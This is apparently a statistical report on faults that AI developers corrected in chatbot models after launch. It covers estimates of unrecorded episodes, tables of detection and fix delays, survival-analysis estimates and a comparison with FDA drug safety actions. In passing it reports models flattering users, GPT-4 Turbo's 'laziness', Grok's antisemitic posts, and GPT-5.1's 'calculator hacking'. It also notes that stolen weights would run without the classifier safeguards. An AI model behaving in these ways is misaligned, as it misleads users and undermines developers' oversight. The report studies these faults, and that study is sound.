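If 15 episodes are known, about 13 are missing, for a total of about 28. This estimate is very imprecise. The standard error is about 10, which gives a range for the total from 15, the number already known, to about 48. Finding one press report of GPT-5.3's teasers from before OpenAI fixed them would add one episode to both the second list and the overlap, and lower the estimated total to 24.

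Even these lists are not independent, because journalists read release notes and companies respond to press reports. Lists that feed each other overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 40 faults and each list has 10. Independent lists would share two or three. If reporters take some of their stories from the release notes and the overlap rises to six, the formula gives

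(11 × 11)/7 − 1 ≈ 16

and more than half of the faults disappear from the estimate.

OpenAI's figure may also be pushed the other way, upward, by differences between its release notes and its postmortems. The release notes contain many small repairs that no newspaper would cover, while the postmortems deal with conspicuous failures. Lists that cover different kinds of fault overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. Neither list can include faults that OpenAI repaired silently before any user noticed. OpenAI has probably had many more episodes than the 15 on record, perhaps twice as many.

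The method fails completely for Anthropic. The company's release notes for its apps cover both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but they mention none of the six confirmed Claude episodes. With one list empty, the formula returns the length of the other:

(1 × 7)/1 − 1 = 6

This is not evidence that nothing is missing.

Some missing episodes would involve models that already have a recorded fault, so they would not raise the base rate. If 13 more episodes were spread at random over OpenAI's 18 models, about four of the eight models with no recorded fix would have at least one, raising the company's share of models with any fix from 56% to about 78%. If the missing faults were serious as often as the known ones (2 in 15), they would add one or two serious faults and bring the overall serious share to 8% to 10%. That estimate may be too high, because dangerous behavior attracts more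 attention than an annoying tone and so is less likely to be missing from the record.

### What a frozen copy would keep

A copy of a model's weights saved on launch day preserves any faults in those weights, but not faults that came from later updates or from the developer's instructions or software.

| In a copy taken at launch | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 4 | 15% |
| Never present | 16 | 62% |
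| Unclear | 6 | 23% |

The four faults that would remain in a launch-day copy are GPT-5's weak response to distress, the goblin habit, and Grok 4's two odd habits when searching the web. The Grok habits would show up only if the new owner connected the model to a search tool. The six unclear cases include GPT-4's laziness, which may have begun a few days after GPT-4 Turbo's launch, and several faults in tone that could have come from either training or instructions. Depending on how many of these six it would keep, a launch-day copy would have between 15% and 38% of the recorded faults and would never have had the rest.

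A launch-day copy would keep one of the three serious faults, because a copy of GPT-5 would never receive the retraining that improved its answers to people in distress. The date of the copy can matter as much as the choice of model. A copy of GPT-4o made at launch in May 2024 would have avoided the flattering update, but one made on April 26, 2025 would have kept it permanently.

These figures cover only faults that developers corrected, and a stolen copy of a model also lacks protections that were never in its weights. For example, Claude Fable 5's main defenses against misuse are classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor requests. They send requests about topics such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress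 on offensive hacking tasks. Someone who stole only Fable 5's weights would have the abilities of the restricted Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

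## How soon after launch problems appeared and were fixed

The time a problem takes to appear can be measured from the model's launch or from the release of the change that caused it. For GPT-4o, the two figures are very different. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, 2024, and on April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI, the model was clearly falling short of expectations by Sunday, April 27, which was 349 days after launch and three days after the update began rolling out.

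The time since launch matters to someone deciding how long to wait before trusting a new model. The time since the update that introduced a problem better measures how quickly a developer and its users notice it, and a model can be updated many times. For example, the name chat-latest in OpenAI's API always points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved it to a new snapshot on June 24, 2026, and again on October 7.

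### Delays for 26 episodes

The table covers the 24 confirmed episodes behind the main count, plus the garbled ChatGPT answers and the voice-mode bug. "Model's age" is the number of days from the launch of the model named in the first column until the fault went live. The last three columns count days on the second clock. Many of these figures are upper limits, because a source may show only that something had happened by a certain day. A dash means no dated public report came before the company's own notice. Where only the launch month is known, the calculation uses the 15th.

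| Fault | Cause location | Level | Went live | Model's age | First report | Acknowledged | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled ChatGPT answers | Software | 2 | Feb 20, 2024 | Unclear | — | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5: router failure | Software | 2 | Aug 7, 2025 | 0 | — | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 3: antisemitic posts | Instructions | 3 | Jul 7, 2025 | 142 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 4.5: degraded Haiku answers | Not stated | 2 | Nov 3, 2025 | 35 | — | 1 | 1 |
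| Grok 3: "white genocide" | Instructions | 2 | May 14, 2025 | 88 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6: poor image understanding | Software | 2 | Sep 22, 2026 | 19 | — | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 4.7: length limits | Instructions | 2 | Apr 16, 2026 | 0 | — | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o: flattery | Weights | 3 | Apr 24, 2025 | 346 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| o4-mini: content flags | Weights | Unrated | May 31, 2025 | 45 | — | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4: searches for Musk's views | Weights | 2 | Jul 9, 2025 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
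| Grok 4: surname | Weights | 1 | Jul 9, 2025 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 4: corrupted characters | Software | 2 | Aug 25, 2025 | 102 | — | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5: cold tone | Not stated | 1 | Aug 7, 2025 | 0 | — | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3: teasers | Not stated | 1 | Mar 3, 2026 | 0 | — | 13 | 13 |
| Claude 4.6: lost reasoning | Software | 2 | Mar 26, 2026 | 49 | — | 28 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5: faulty word choice | Software | 2 | Aug 26, 2025 | 437 | — | 14 | 17 |
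| GPT-6: flattery | Not stated | 1 | Oct 7, 2026 | 34 | — | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2: shortened thinking | Software | 2 | Jan 10, 2026 | 30 | — | 25 | 25 |
| Claude 4: misrouted requests | Software | 2 | Aug 5, 2025 | 82 | About 5 | 35 | 30 |
| GPT-5: weak response to distress | Weights | 3 | Aug 7, 2025 | 0 | — | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo: laziness | Weights | 2 | Nov 11, 2023 | 5 | 27 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1: goblins | Weights | 1 | Nov 12, 2025 | 0 | About 120 | 168 | 125, in part |
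| Grok 3: ignored sources | Instructions | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | By Feb 23, 2025 | Feb 23, 2025 | By Feb 23, 2025 |
| GPT-4o: missed image requests | Not stated | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | — | May 12, 2025 | May 12, 2025 |
| GPT-5: language switching | Software | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | — | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
| ChatGPT voice: repeated instructions | Not stated | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | — | Jan 20, 2026 | Jan 20, 2026 |

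Of the 22 episodes with a known or probable start date, nine began with the release of a new model or variant and 13 with a later change.

AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that on May 15, 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI acknowledged two bugs that had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for about 48 hours, and declared them fixed the next day. This episode may belong in the table, but the count excludes it because the evidence is one secondhand summary. Including it would raise the number of models with a fault of level 2 or above from 13 to 14.

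### Typical delays

Each cell gives the median number of days from when the fault went live, then the range and the number of episodes.

| Group | To first report | To acknowledgement | To fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 (0–120; 8) | 6.5 (0–168; 22) | 7 (1–125; 22) |
| Level 1 | 63 (6–120; 2) | 13 (6–168; 5) | 13 (6–125; 5) |
| Level 2 | 4 (0–27; 4) | 6 (0–35; 13) | 6 (1–75; 13) |
| Level 3 | 1.5 (1–2; 2) | 2 (1–57; 3) | 5 (1–57; 3) |
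| Weights | 6 (2–120; 5) | 6 (2–168; 7) | 6 (5–125; 7) |
| Instructions | 0.5 (0–1; 2) | 2 (1–7; 3) | 2 (1–4; 3) |
| Serving and product software | 5 (1 case) | 9 (0–35; 8) | 11.5 (1–30; 8) |
| Cause not stated | No cases | 10.5 (1–22; 4) | 10.5 (1–22; 4) |

The median fault lasted about a week, but the longest lasted four months or more. Developers fixed the median serious fault faster than the median trivial one. However, the median for serious faults comes from only three cases, and one of them, GPT-5's weak response to people in distress, lasted eight weeks.

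The median time to fix faults in the weights is short because, in the four quickest cases, developers avoided retraining the model, which takes time. OpenAI reverted GPT-4o and o4-mini to earlier snapshots, and xAI added instructions to Grok 4. The other three faults in the weights took 57, 75 and 125 days to fix.

How soon a company acknowledges a fault depends as much on its habits as on how fast it notices the fault. In seven OpenAI episodes, the earliest acknowledgement on record is the announcement of the fix. In four other episodes, the developer had at least partly fixed the fault before acknowledging it. Even a person affected by a fault may not recognize it until the company explains. After OpenAI announced the o4-mini rollback, a user who had already given up on a conversation wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* that the fault might be why a request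 to rewrite some text there had kept getting flagged.

These delays are probably shorter than is typical, because the table can include only faults that somebody found and a developer corrected. It omits any fault that began in early 2026 and is still unnoticed, for example, even though that delay would be among the longest.

### Conspicuous and subtle faults

We would expect conspicuous faults to surface within days and subtle ones within weeks or months. To test this, we classed a fault as conspicuous if one bad answer is enough to show an ordinary user that something is wrong. Seven of the 22 dated faults were conspicuous: the garbled answers, the corrupted characters, GPT-4o's flattery and four of Grok's faults. The other 15 were subtle.

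| | Episodes | Median days to fix | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 7 | 5 | 1–8 |
| Subtle | 15 | 15 | 1–125 |

The delays fit the guess fairly well. If conspicuousness made no difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in 25, according to a standard rank test. But four of the seven conspicuous faults come from a single chatbot, and the faults were sorted after the delays were known, which makes a clear gap more likely. GPT-4's laziness is also hard to classify, because a user can see that one task is unfinished but not that the model has generally become less willing to finish tasks. Counting it as conspicuous would extend that group's range of delays from 8 days to 75.

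Developers fixed five of the 15 subtle faults within a week, including the o4-mini fault that OpenAI's automated monitoring detected. In two slower cases, the developer had complaints but no clear lead. When negative reports about Claude jumped on August 29, 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change to its servers. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first.

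A slow correction doesn't always mean slow detection. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its cut to Claude Code's default reasoning effort, although users had complained quickly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. (This is one of the doubtful cases, so it is not in the medians.)

### Why a new model has no clean record yet

As of December 5, 2026, 18 days after its release, GPT-6.2 had no confirmed faults. This is weak evidence in its favor, because eight of the 13 models with a confirmed fault of level 2 or above also had no acknowledged faults 18 days after release. None of the three models with a serious fault had a serious one acknowledged by then.

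Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still well. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) calls these cases censored, meaning that the patient may relapse after the record ends. Counting these patients as cured would make the treatment look too good, and leaving them out would discard the months of good health that doctors observed.

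The Kaplan–Meier method, named after the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, solves this by counting each case only for as long as someone was watching it. Each time a fault comes to light, the method asks what share of the models still under observation got through that day without one. Multiplying these shares gives the chance of getting through the whole period:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … for every day up to *t* on which a fault came to light

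Here *S*(*t*) is the estimated share of models with no known fault by day *t*, *d* is the number of models whose first fault became known on a given day, and *n* is the number under observation just before that day. Models whose records have ended are removed from *n* but not counted as faulty.

The next table shows the arithmetic for five models from the launch list, chosen only as examples. A fault counts as discovered when the developer acknowledges it.

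| Day after launch | What happened | Models under observation | Share with no known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Anthropic acknowledged a fault in Claude 4.7 | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 18 | GPT-6.2's record ended | 4 | 80% |
| 22 | OpenAI acknowledged a fault in GPT-6 | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 67 | GPT-6.1's record ended | 2 | 53% |
| 149 | GPT-5.6's record ended | 1 | 53% |

The estimated share with a fault is therefore 47%. This method includes GPT-6.2 only for the 18 days it went without a fault. Treating it as fault-free throughout would give two out of five, or 40%, and leaving it out would give two out of four, or 50%.

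### The method applied to the launch list

For all 52 models, the time to the first fault of the relevant level runs from the model's date in the launch list to the date the developer acknowledged the fault. The list puts o4-mini in the same row as the older o3-mini. Observation ends on December 5, 2026 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and at the end of 2025 for Google's, Meta's and xAI's, because the record of their faults is very thin after that.

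| Fault | Known within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year | 95% interval at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed fault | 15% | 26% | 36% | 24–51% |
| Level 2 or above | 12% | 20% | 25% | 15–40% |
| Level 3 or above | 0% | 2% | 7% | 2–22% |

These one-year figures are close to the plain shares of 35%, 25% and 6%, partly because most models on the list have been observed for many months. The plain level 2 share also includes a fault acknowledged about 451 days after Claude 3.5's launch, too late for the one-year figure. Extending the level 2 estimate to that day raises it to 29%, but only 22 models were still under observation by then. Clark and colleagues warn that estimates at the far end of such a curve are often too uncertain to interpret.

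About four fifths of the level 2 faults expected in a model's first year are known within 90 days of release. A model that reaches 18 days, GPT-6.2's age, without an acknowledged fault still has about a 17% chance of having one acknowledged at level 2 or above by its first anniversary.

### How replacement cuts observation short

OpenAI now retires models from ChatGPT much sooner than it used to, although it often keeps them in the API for longer.

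| Model | Launched | Left ChatGPT | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | February 13, 2026 | 641 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 190 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | March 11, 2026 | 119 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | December 23, 2026 (planned) | 167 |

Ending each OpenAI model's observation when it left ChatGPT, where that date is known, changes the one-year level 2 estimate by less than half a percentage point. But this adjustment can't account for faults that would have appeared only if a model had stayed available longer. If every model had been withdrawn after 119 days, as GPT-5.1 was from ChatGPT, the count would have included only one of its three serious faults. OpenAI released the flattering update 346 days after GPT-4o's launch, and Grok 3 praised Hitler almost five months after its own. Keeping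 models available for less time could therefore lower the recorded rate per model without making chatbots safer, because the next bad update would come under a newer model's name.

Replacing a model can also violate an assumption of the method. Clark and colleagues explain that patients who drop out of a trial must be as likely to relapse later as those who stay. This assumption fails when patients leave because of side effects, and also when a developer replaces a model partly because of a fault. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, for example, has no recorded fix, and OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT within four months. If developers often deal with faults by replacing the model, the estimates are too low.

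### A precedent from drug safety

Drug regulators also approve products after limited testing and learn more once the public uses them. In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals over safety, new "boxed" warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and public announcements of new risks. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they found 123 of these events, only three of which were withdrawals, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics* (2017).

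KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* reported that 71 of the drugs studied, or 32%, were affected, with a median of 4.2 years between approval and the first safety action. The study's researchers had earlier found that most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, so they could easily miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Deployment simulations can similarly miss faults that occur once in ten million conversations.

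The share depends heavily on which events count, just as the share of AI models with fixes depends on whether all fixes count or only serious ones. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also counted new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label. By that standard, 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action, though the FDA's faster approval route for these drugs may also have raised the share.

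Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, compared drugs approved before and after the FDA gained more power to monitor them under a 2007 law. The share with a safety action within five years fell from 20.7% to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among drugs that had one, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This suggests that stronger monitoring can shorten delays, and better monitoring of AI models might do the same without changing how many turn out to have faults.

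The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A drug stays chemically the same, so time can be measured from one start date, but a developer can change a chat model many times under one name. The FDA decides when a drug needs a new warning and publishes it, while AI developers mostly decide what to disclose. A new warning usually leaves the drug unchanged, whereas the count of AI models includes only those that received a correction. The severity categories also don't match. The drug events range from relatively minor to deadly, so neither the 25% of models with a fault of level 2 or above nor the 6% with a serious one is directly comparable to the 32% for drugs.

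The time scales differ even more. Doernberg and colleagues class an FDA review as prolonged only if it lasts more than 400 days, over three times as long as GPT-5.1 spent in ChatGPT. Drug side effects can take years to develop and to be distinguished from ordinary illness, while anyone can see a chatbot's bad answer immediately. But some chatbot harms, such as emotional dependence, may also develop slowly. ChatGPT turned four on November 30, 2026, so no model in the count has been public for as long as the median delay in the drug study.
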